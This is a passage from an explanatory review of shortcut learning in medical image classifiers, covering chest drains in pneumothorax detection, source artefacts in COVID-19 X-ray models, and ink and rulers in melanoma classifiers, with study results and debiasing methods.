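The test set of randomly chosen X-rays rules out the smaller sample as the explanation for the drop. On the fully matched set, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, the variables developers are most likely to have, would have revealed almost none of the problem. Adding symptoms to the matching also evened out the fracture risk between the two most-used scanners, which fits the idea that staff send different patients to different machines.

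However, the model was weak. Its training set contained only 572 X-rays with a fracture. The researchers shrank every image to 299 × 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and compressed the 2,048 resulting features to the 10 combinations that varied most. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. The compression therefore kept a lot of information about the scanner and may well have lost the fine detail of a fracture. These choices let the researchers train many models quickly, but also made a shortcut more likely.

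In the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on the test results of the Adelaide detector mentioned above, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The detector was trained on about twice as many images, and fractures were four times as common among them. It also located the hip joint and examined only that area, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which left out the edges of the X-ray. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result shows that a hip-fracture network doesn't have to depend on hospital routine.

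Reliance on routine can also mislead a doctor who uses the score. A doctor who knows that the patient is 85 and has just fallen may treat the network's output as separate evidence. If the output already reflects some of this information, picked up from the image, the doctor counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent. It reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

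### Why an external test can miss the problem

The metal tokens on X-rays look different at other hospitals than at Mount Sinai, so a network that relies on Mount Sinai's tokens is likely to do worse elsewhere. But chest drains are a standard treatment for pneumothorax at hospitals everywhere, so the correlation between drains and pneumothorax can also hold in external data.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) provide a direct test in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test set had 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax images with a drain changed. These are the average AUCs after training on 24,000 images:

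| Pneumothorax images in the test set | Internal test (CheXpert) | External test (NIH) |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

In the external data, the AUC was 0.811 for patients with drains and 0.655 for those without. This gap of 0.156 was nearly double the 0.080 gap at the original hospital. A developer who tested only on external patients with drains might have concluded that the network transferred well, because its AUC on the internal test, which included both groups, was 0.810.

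None of the X-rays without pneumothorax in these test sets had a drain, so in the "all with drains" condition the drain alone was enough to identify pneumothorax. This may have inflated the scores for that condition. It doesn't affect the result for untreated patients, which matters more in practice.

A useful external test therefore needs enough untreated cases, scored separately. Some process variables in the hip study probably raise the same problem. A scanner is specific to one hospital, but many emergency departments prioritize patients who have fallen and can't walk.

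Several groups have reported detectors that are less affected by drains. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, isolated the lungs, classified small patches of them, and reported comparable performance with and without drains. The simpler remedy in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* was to exclude images with drains and mark the pneumothorax itself on the rest. The paper's two systems reached AUCs above 0.94.

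In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial product on 2,557 studies from Australia and the United States. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the most urgent kind. They had set an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and by that standard the product was not worse in any of the subgroups they examined, including those defined by drains.

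### Drains and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers work better for one sex than the other, depending on the disease, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. Another study had ruled out breast shadows as the cause, although anatomy had seemed a natural explanation. Olesen and colleagues found that chest drains could explain much of the difference for pneumothorax.

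| Group | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In CheXpert, men and women with pneumothorax have chest drains about equally often, but among patients without pneumothorax, men have them more often. A network that reacts to drains will therefore give falsely high scores to more of these men than women. When Olesen and colleagues tested their networks on the natural mix of CheXpert patients, performance differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When they equalised the share of drains in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that the difference disappeared, and they also saw differences in the patients' other diseases that might contribute.

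They found a similar pattern for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. The suspected cue was the cables of an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's activity. In the images they checked without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of those from the group the network did worst on and 10% of those from the group it did best on. In the images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. So the network tended to do worse when cables were present without the disease or missing with it.

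Fairness audits usually compare scores by sex, age or race. Such an audit could detect the gap but not its cause, and a developer might respond by adding more images of the disadvantaged sex, even though equal numbers of male and female images had not removed the gap in the earlier studies.

### Tests on newer models

Many newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from a fixed list of labels. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, without training them further on the task. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax when a chest drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score adjusted for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such advantage, but in a separate test on Boston X-rays its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

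Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They froze its image network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using NIH images. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, and there was no notable difference between men and women. The 0.028 gap is much smaller than the 0.17 in the 2020 study, but the two may not be comparable. The published counts split patients without pneumothorax, as well as those with it, by whether they had a drain. If the AUCs use the same split, patients with drains are compared only to each other, and the classifier can't use the drain to detect pneumothorax.

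The drain labels are also unreliable. People checked the pneumothorax images for drains, but a neural network labelled the rest. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Sourget and colleagues used the same kind of automatic labels.

Neither the NIH collection nor CheXpert originally recorded drains, so researchers still have to supply the labels. For an experiment on the NIH images, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate on held-out images, but nobody hand-checked the labels it then assigned for the experiment. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* also used a detector to label drains in CheXpert. That detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident.

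## COVID-19 classifiers trained on two separate image sources

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and often slow, but nearly every hospital had an X-ray machine. Many research groups therefore tried to train networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. Public collections held plenty of X-rays from before the pandemic, but images of the new disease were rare, so researchers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another.

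DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call the result near worst-case confounding. If one source supplies all the positive images and the other all the negative ones, every consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. A network can then reach 100% sensitivity and specificity on internal test data by recognising only the source, without learning anything about lungs. By the formula used for the pneumonia detectors, its AUC is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. In Zech's most skewed cohorts, recognising only the source gave an AUC of just 0.76, because both hospitals also supplied many patients without pneumonia.

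Some image sources differed in something as basic as the patients' age. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, found that 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed took comparison images from a pneumonia collection whose patients were all aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could do well by telling children from adults.

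### Two datasets, each tested on the other

DeGrave and colleagues built Dataset I to replicate the usual practice of combining images from two separate sources. Dataset II was meant to have fewer confounders, since both of its sources came from the same region of Spain and were published by the same research team. The table gives the size of each full collection.

| | Positive images | Negative images |
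|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays of 262 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at the NIH Clinical Center |
| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

The researchers discarded side views and X-rays of patients lying down, and kept each patient's images in the same part of the split. They trained DenseNet-121 networks, an architecture used in several published COVID-19 systems, and tested each network on held-out images from its own training dataset and on images from the other dataset.

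The networks trained on Dataset I did well on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Half of a perfect AUC is chance level, so "half" presumably refers to the margin above chance. More surprisingly, the networks trained on Dataset II also did well internally and badly on Dataset I. Its positive and negative images came from the same region but were still not alike enough. PadChest, the source of the negative images, covers a single hospital and an earlier period, and X-ray equipment may have changed before the positive images were taken. That difference is hard to avoid when the negative images predate the pandemic.

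A drop in performance on outside data does not by itself prove that a network used a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations. One was that large networks are especially prone to learning spurious cues, so they also tried AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression that only weighs 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs. The drop was no smaller with these models. It also remained when they trained a network to detect COVID-19 alone, instead of together with 14 other findings.

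The gap could also have arisen because "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays printed in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. A network that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would miss such patients. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The gap persisted, which left spurious correlations as the best explanation.

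### From heatmaps to the marker swap

To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers started with saliency maps. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the X-ray with reference images, here COVID-19-negative ones from the training set. It blends each reference gradually into the X-ray and measures how strongly the output reacts to each pixel along the way:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

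Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a reference image, f is the network's output, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of the blend.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers for the patient's left or right side, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, and the researchers attributed the areas' importance to differences in patient position and beam direction.

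A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what changes would alter its prediction. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into apparent positives and the reverse. For each direction, one network alters images while an adversarial network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training also penalises differences between an original image and the result of converting it to the other class and back, which discourages the networks from producing an X-ray that looks like a different patient's.

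The generative networks made the lungs whiter to add the disease and darker to remove it, much as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included cues that affected their predictions. But the networks had changed the lungs and the markers together, so this experiment could not separate their effects.

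To test whether the side markers affected the network's predictions, the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and left the rest of each image alone. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, in case pasting in any rectangle would affect its predictions. In a similar test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images.

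| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative patient's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1) / (n + 1) when r of n random patches have a larger effect. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. That would raise a network's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half.

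This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the suspected cue and the output changed. However, the figures are for individual images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect on the output, but not how often it determines the diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that work at the second hospital too

Like chest drains, some of the cues in the COVID-19 images appeared in more than one dataset. DeGrave and colleagues found that positive and negative patients differed in position in both datasets, and that this cue carried over from one to the other. They also trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and these networks worked well on outside images. If men tested positive more often than women at both hospitals, a COVID-19 classifier that used sex as a cue would score higher on both the internal and external tests.

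The researchers therefore warned that an external test alone may not expose a shortcut. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it was lost on outside data and shortcuts that also worked on that data could explain some of the rest.

That conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured the second part. The experiment on sex shows that a network could use it, but not that these classifiers did. The pneumonia classifier that Janizek, Erion and DeGrave tested had shown no sign of using it. The evidence for positioning is stronger, because moving the shoulders changed the output.

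### Why training a network to ignore the source fails

Janizek and his co-authors had already shown that adversarial training can make a pneumonia classifier rely less on the direction of the X-ray beam. It would seem natural to do the same with the source of the image. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of methods, applies this principle by training a network to use features that look the same in every source.

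Adversarial training to remove source information works only if the source and the label are at least partly separate. When all positives come from one source and all negatives from the other, the source of each training image determines its label, so penalising the network for encoding the source also penalises it for encoding the disease. If the adversary can't predict the source from the classifier's score, the score can't predict the diagnosis either, and the classifier's AUC on those images is 0.5.

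Matching and reweighting fail for the same reason. Zech and colleagues could balance their cohorts because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. Dataset I has no positive NIH images to match with the negative ones or to weight more heavily. Techniques that help with weaker associations don't work when the association is perfect, Janizek explains in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three authors worked.

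The remedy has to come from the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution supply both positive and negative images. Better records would also help with cues that can vary within each source, such as the direction of the beam. A developer can correct for beam direction if both directions occur among the positives and among the negatives. A scanner setting that never varies within a source cannot be separated from the diagnosis, even if it is recorded.

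### Cropping the image to the lungs

Cropping images to the lungs removes the markers and arrows without having to know which of them matter. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined this with several other precautions. They avoided images copied from publications, preferred raw files, left out the collection of images from young children and used only frontal views. They used other kinds of pneumonia as the negative class instead of healthy lungs. A program then found the lungs and cropped each image to a rectangle around them.

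The researchers' best network had an AUC of 0.997 when all six sources were mixed in both training and testing. They found this suspicious because expert radiologists have trouble diagnosing COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. They then trained networks on one source per class and tested them on sources the networks had never seen. The image counts come from the preprint *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021).

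| Training sources (COVID-19 / pneumonia) | Images in internal test | Internal AUC | Images in external test | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover / NIH | 30 | 1.00 | 947 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region / Valencia hospital | 97 | 0.96 | 849 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 10 COVID-19 images and 20 others, but the external tests are much larger. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so whatever this network had learned to associate with COVID-19 was apparently more common in the new pneumonia images than in the new COVID-19 ones. That can easily happen if the network had learned an artifact of image processing, but is hard to explain if it had learned signs of the disease. Taking both classes from one region helped but still left a wide gap, as it had for DeGrave and colleagues.

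Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that some shortcuts worked on images from other sources. The Valencia network correctly classified 88% of COVID-19 images from Arkansas, and the Hannover network 68%. This is weak evidence because the Arkansas collection supplied only positive images, so a network that simply labelled more patients positive would also do better on it.

A rectangle around the lungs still includes the heart and other tissue. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, removed everything outside the outline of the lungs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct; 1 is perfect. The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on the lungs alone. When they trained networks to identify an image's source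 instead, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.78, but it was still 0.91 for lung-only images from RSNA, one large collection.

In a further test, Teixeira and colleagues trained a network on COVID-19 images from some sources, tested it on COVID-19 images from others, and reached an AUC of 0.9. They took this as evidence that the network was recognising the disease. But RSNA supplied negative images for both training and testing, so a network that had learned to label RSNA images as negative would have benefited in both. The researchers acknowledge that the test had some bias.

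Cropping an image to the lungs can't remove cues within the lung region. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. The rest of the image can also reveal its source. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks identified the source with an AUC of at least 0.92 after the lungs had been removed.

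Some studies did find that isolating the lungs helped. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* reports that it raised mean accuracy on external data by 4.7%, though internal tests still overestimated performance. In *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, which studied lung nodules rather than COVID-19, isolating the lungs alone made both internal and external results worse. The best external results came from also suppressing the ribs in the image.

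The problem also occurs with CT scans. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) used three-dimensional scans from the United States, China, Iran and Russia. Its networks could identify COVID-19 within the dataset they were trained on, but their AUCs fell close to 0.5 on a different one.

Not every COVID-19 classifier collapsed in this way. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the original hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. At a fixed threshold, the model detected about half of the infected patients. These AUCs are well below 0.997, but they are more believable for a task that radiologists find difficult.

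### None ready for the clinic

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper and preprint from January to early October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and examined 61 in detail (62 in the accepted journal version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*). They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

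Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only an internal test. One of the 13 that claimed an external test had used data already in its training set. The reviewers traced some errors of this kind to "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other public collections and released under a new name. A developer could download two of them without realising that they shared images. The reviewers rated 45 papers at high risk of bias in the choice of patients alone.

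The verdict reflects small samples, missing confidence intervals and poor documentation in the studies, as well as shortcuts. Roberts and colleagues did not test each network to see what it had learned. They excluded several papers from prominent journals because the methods were not described well enough to reproduce.

These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

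### The dispute over explanation methods

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use a COVID-19 classifier until someone has examined it with explanation methods such as saliency maps and generative networks. They argue that developers must also check what the network relies on, because external tests can miss a shortcut that also works on the external data. Roberts and colleagues also recommend saliency maps.

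Others who used these methods on COVID-19 classifiers were less confident. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained their Hannover network with 80 images per class from two of the outside sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They then used Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, to check whether the network had learned to recognize the disease or had only learned more shortcuts, but the result was inconclusive. Teixeira and colleagues call such techniques "not definitive". They also warn that researchers often show a few handpicked heatmaps, and they averaged their own over the whole test set to avoid this. Janizek agrees that a network can appear to work well on a handful of X-rays and show problems only across many.

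Zech and colleagues had already identified side markers as a cue in 2018, so DeGrave and colleagues knew what a bright spot in the corner of a heatmap might mean. Researchers disagree about whether a heatmap would also alert someone to a shortcut that nobody already suspects. They are still testing the practical value of the maps as well. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines three explanation methods on classifiers trained on the NIH X-rays.

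## Rulers, ink marks and surrounding skin in melanoma images

A doctor places a ruler beside a mole when they only suspect melanoma, whereas a chest drain appears on an X-ray after the diagnosis. Melanoma is the deadliest form of skin cancer, and doctors commonly use a diameter of 6 mm to help judge whether a mole might be melanoma. According to Dermatology Times, accurate measurements also help doctors decide which patients are urgent and track how a mole changes. Rulers therefore tend to appear beside worrying moles. Some doctors also mark the mole's location on the skin with surgical ink.

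A network that learns to use rulers or ink marks relies partly on the doctor's own judgement. A doctor who then consults the network risks counting that judgement twice, a problem Badgeley and colleagues simulated for hip fractures. The network may also raise a false alarm about a harmless mole that someone measured routinely.

### The source of the ruler story

Writers on AI often mention a skin-cancer classifier that was reportedly more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. The usual source is Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page commentary on two letters about automated diagnosis. As the story is usually told, the group noticed this in its own algorithm, and the explanation offered is that rulers were more common in the malignant images in its dataset.

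This is an observation about a trained model with a plausible explanation attached. The group did not publish an accompanying experiment, such as a comparison of the same moles with and without a ruler, so we can't tell from the story how large the effect was or whether the ruler itself changed the output.

People who repeat the remark tend to link it to a Stanford research classifier, which *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* introduced in 2017. Its developers trained it on 129,450 clinical images covering 2,032 diseases and tested it against 21 dermatologists. Three of the developers, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, also co-wrote the commentary, so the remark may well concern that classifier or a closely related one, though shared authorship doesn't establish that.

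### The same moles with and without ink

The best evidence on surgical ink comes from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019), which tested a commercially available neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a skin-surface microscope.

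Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles (107 benign and 23 melanomas) without ink, drew on the surrounding skin with a gentian violet surgical marker, and photographed them again. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked images by hand. The table shows their results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
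|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the mole | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Without ink, 22 of the 39 moles that the network flagged were melanomas (56%), compared with 23 of 81 (28%) with ink. The drop in specificity was highly significant (p < 0.001). Sensitivity rose because the network flagged one more melanoma, so the increase means very little.

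The AUC fell by only 0.047 because every mole in the second set had ink. The ink raised the scores of benign and malignant moles alike, so most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles. But the threshold for flagging a mole didn't change, and dozens of benign moles crossed it. In a clinic that marks only some moles, an inked benign mole could also outrank an unmarked melanoma, so the AUC would probably fall by more than 0.047.

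The network still used the mole itself, since it detected 22 of the 23 melanomas when there was no ink in the image. This fault is milder than the one in the invented example at the start, where the best rule ignored the mole entirely. The pneumothorax detector did worst on untreated patients, whereas the harm measured here is false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary surgery.

Heatmaps indicated that the blue markings caused the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, but outsiders can't check this because the training data are proprietary. The experiment shows that ink raised the scores, but not how the network came to respond to it.

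The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the images that never had ink, so removing the ink can't fully explain the improvement. Cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the mole fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped.

### What pairing rules out

Suppose that a researcher took an existing archive instead and found that a network gave inked moles an average score of 0.70 and all other moles 0.30. The difference of 0.40 would be the sum of two quantities:

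difference in average score = average effect of the ink on the inked moles + difference that would remain if no mole had ink

Doctors ink moles that look dangerous, so the second quantity may be large. The ink could account for all of the 0.40 or none of it. A network that ignored ink and judged every mole correctly would still give higher scores to the inked ones.

Photographing each mole in both conditions makes the second quantity zero, because both groups contain the same moles, with the same patients, diagnoses and appearance. Two photographs taken one after the other can still differ slightly in angle or pressure on the skin, but these differences would have to raise the score for dozens of benign moles to produce this result.

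DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays, but they reported the effect for individual images. Winkler and colleagues had 130 pairs, so they could also measure how often the artefact changed the answer. Their design can only test an artefact that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't show how often doctors ink moles in ordinary practice. With 23 melanomas, the confidence interval for sensitivity without ink ran from 79% to 99.2%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on how melanomas were classified.

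### Scale bars from several manufacturers

Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues later applied the paired design to rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), again testing a marketed network. According to Physician's Weekly, the network was Moleanalyzer-pro, made by the German company FotoFinder and trained on more than 150,000 images. The researchers prepared seven sets of images of the same 130 moles, again 107 benign and 23 malignant, without scale bars or with bars from different manufacturers.

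They added the bars digitally, so the mole in each pair was identical down to the pixel, without the small differences found between two photographs. However, a network might react to traces of the editing instead of the bar. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, report that the study checked this and found no significant difference between digital bars and real rulers, and describe the level of bias from rulers as similar to that from ink.

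The study provides the controlled comparison that the ruler story lacked, although for a different classifier. It also treats rulers as more than one cue, since scale bars differ in design. A network unaffected by one manufacturer's bar may still be affected by another's, so testing only one does not rule out the problem.

The 2019 paper advised doctors to avoid ink in images meant for a network. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei think it is unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, and that doing so might make the doctors' own work worse. The manufacturer of a single product could put the advice in its instructions, but this would only work if every user followed them, and it would not help with images that already exist.

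### Erasing the mole

Besides ink and rulers, a mole in a photograph may be surrounded by dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and colour charts. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the mole in stages to test how well a network could predict the diagnosis from all of these surroundings together.

They worked with research networks and two public image sources. They used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, where the International Skin Imaging Collaboration gathers images from clinics in several countries. For each stage, they trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on images altered in the same way.

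| Version of the images | What the network could still use | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everything | Highest overall |
| Mole blacked out | Its outline and size, and the surrounding skin | Lower |
| Outline covered by a black rectangle | Approximate size and the surrounding skin | Lower again, but above 0.67 |
| Rectangle enlarged to at least 250 × 250 pixels | Mainly the edges of the image | Still above 0.67 |
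| Entirely black | Nothing | 0.50 |

The images measured 299 × 299 pixels, so the enlarged rectangle hid about 70% of a typical picture. The entirely black images tested whether the training and scoring procedure could produce a good result by itself. They gave an AUC exactly at chance level, so the networks in the row above must have used real information near the edges.

The figure of 0.67 is the average AUC of 157 German dermatologists in a separate study. It is a poor benchmark for the networks, despite some dramatic retellings of the comparison, because the dermatologists assessed 100 other images in an electronic questionnaire, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the patient. On the Atlas images, a standard seven-point checklist of visible features reached 0.917. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this high score to the Atlas's editors, who probably chose many of the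 cases as clear examples for students. The networks' results are remarkable because they are well above 0.50, the AUC of random guessing.

It is less clear what information the networks used near the edges. Bissoto and colleagues blame artefacts and other biases in the datasets, though they left the exact causes to later work. They think the remaining skin was unlikely to hold medical information, because it showed none of the features that doctors assess with the usual diagnostic checklists. That argument isn't conclusive, because doctors also consider the patient's age and the mole's position on the body, and the surrounding skin can reveal something about both.

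The procedure also left traces of the mole. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles, and any mole too large for the standard rectangle got a bigger one, so the size of the largest moles remained visible. Centring the rectangle on the mole preserved the mole's position in the frame. For the Atlas, a program drew the outlines, and its mistakes could have left parts of some moles uncovered. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, cite the experiment as a case where the signal lay entirely outside the lesion, but the larger rectangles alone make that claim too strong.

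Bissoto and colleagues also trained networks on the ISIC images and tested them on the Atlas. The scores were lower but still well above chance, and the pattern was the same. The researchers concluded that the two collections may share a bias. As with chest drains, a habit common to doctors everywhere would affect both datasets. Real medical information in the skin would also be present in both, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

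Another limit is that each network learned from images without a visible mole. The experiment shows that the surroundings contain usable information, but a network trained on complete images might make little use of it. There is weak evidence that it does use some. On the moles that the Atlas rates as hardest to diagnose, the networks scored lower than on the others but still above chance, and covering the mole barely changed their performance. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably relying on artefacts for these cases even when the mole was visible.

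They then tried the reverse and gave the networks extra medical information. The ISIC images came with maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules. Adding these maps to the complete images didn't improve the results, and networks given only the mapped structures did worse than networks given only the skin around the mole. However, the maps were fairly crude, showing where a structure is but not whether it looks typical, which matters for the diagnosis.

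### Training a network to ignore ink and rulers

Cropping removed the ink, but an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid cutting off important parts of the image. Automatic methods for isolating the mole have trouble with the artefacts they are supposed to remove, and cropping can't remove ink drawn across a mole. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore left the images unaltered and tried to make the network insensitive to the artefact.

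Their approach resembles the adversarial training that Janizek and colleagues used for the direction of an X-ray beam. That adversary received only the pneumonia score, whereas this one is an auxiliary classifier that uses the network's internal features to predict whether the image contains ink. Training pushes those features towards a state in which the classifier can't detect ink.

The researchers compared two existing techniques and a hybrid:

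- Learning Not to Learn uses gradient reversal. Normally, the auxiliary classifier's error would adjust the shared features so that ink became easier to detect. The technique multiplies that adjustment by a negative number, so the features change in the opposite direction. It also adds a term that discourages the features from carrying information about ink.
- Turning a Blind Eye adds a confusion loss, which is smallest when the auxiliary classifier is completely undecided. If that classifier gives ink a probability of p, the loss is −½ [ln p + ln(1 − p)]. This equals 0.69 at p = 0.5 and rises to 2.31 at p = 0.99.
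- The hybrid combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

The training set of 35,574 ISIC images did not have to produce the same bias as the commercial product, whose data were unavailable. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore created the bias on purpose. For the ink experiment, they deleted every benign image with ink and added 20 altered copies of each malignant one. They skewed another training set in a similar way for rulers. They tested the networks on the paired images from the 2019 ink study, and pasted rulers onto the unmarked ones. These are the average AUCs over six training runs:

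| Method | Ink experiment: no ink | Ink experiment: ink | Ruler experiment: no ruler | Ruler experiment: ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every method reduced the damage, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. None removed it completely, and the best method for ink was not the best for rulers. Developers therefore need test images with the relevant artefact to choose a method, and paired images work well for this.

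The conditions were favourable because the researchers had introduced the biasing artefact themselves, so they knew what it was, and the moles in the test set were easy to classify. Like the method of Janizek and colleagues, this one needs a label for the cue on every training image. A program searched for ink by its colour and people checked the results, while rulers were labelled entirely by people. Untrained people can often do such labelling quickly.

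Results were less consistent when Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained on the original, unskewed data and tried to remove traces of the camera, which they inferred from image size. On ordinary clinical photographs from the Asan collection, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC of one network design from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered another's from 0.704 to 0.617. Bissoto and colleagues had earlier tried to suppress seven artefacts at once and concluded that Learning Not to Learn wasn't ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the seven corrections may have interfered with each other, since nobody had tested them one at a time.

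### Repainting the surrounding skin

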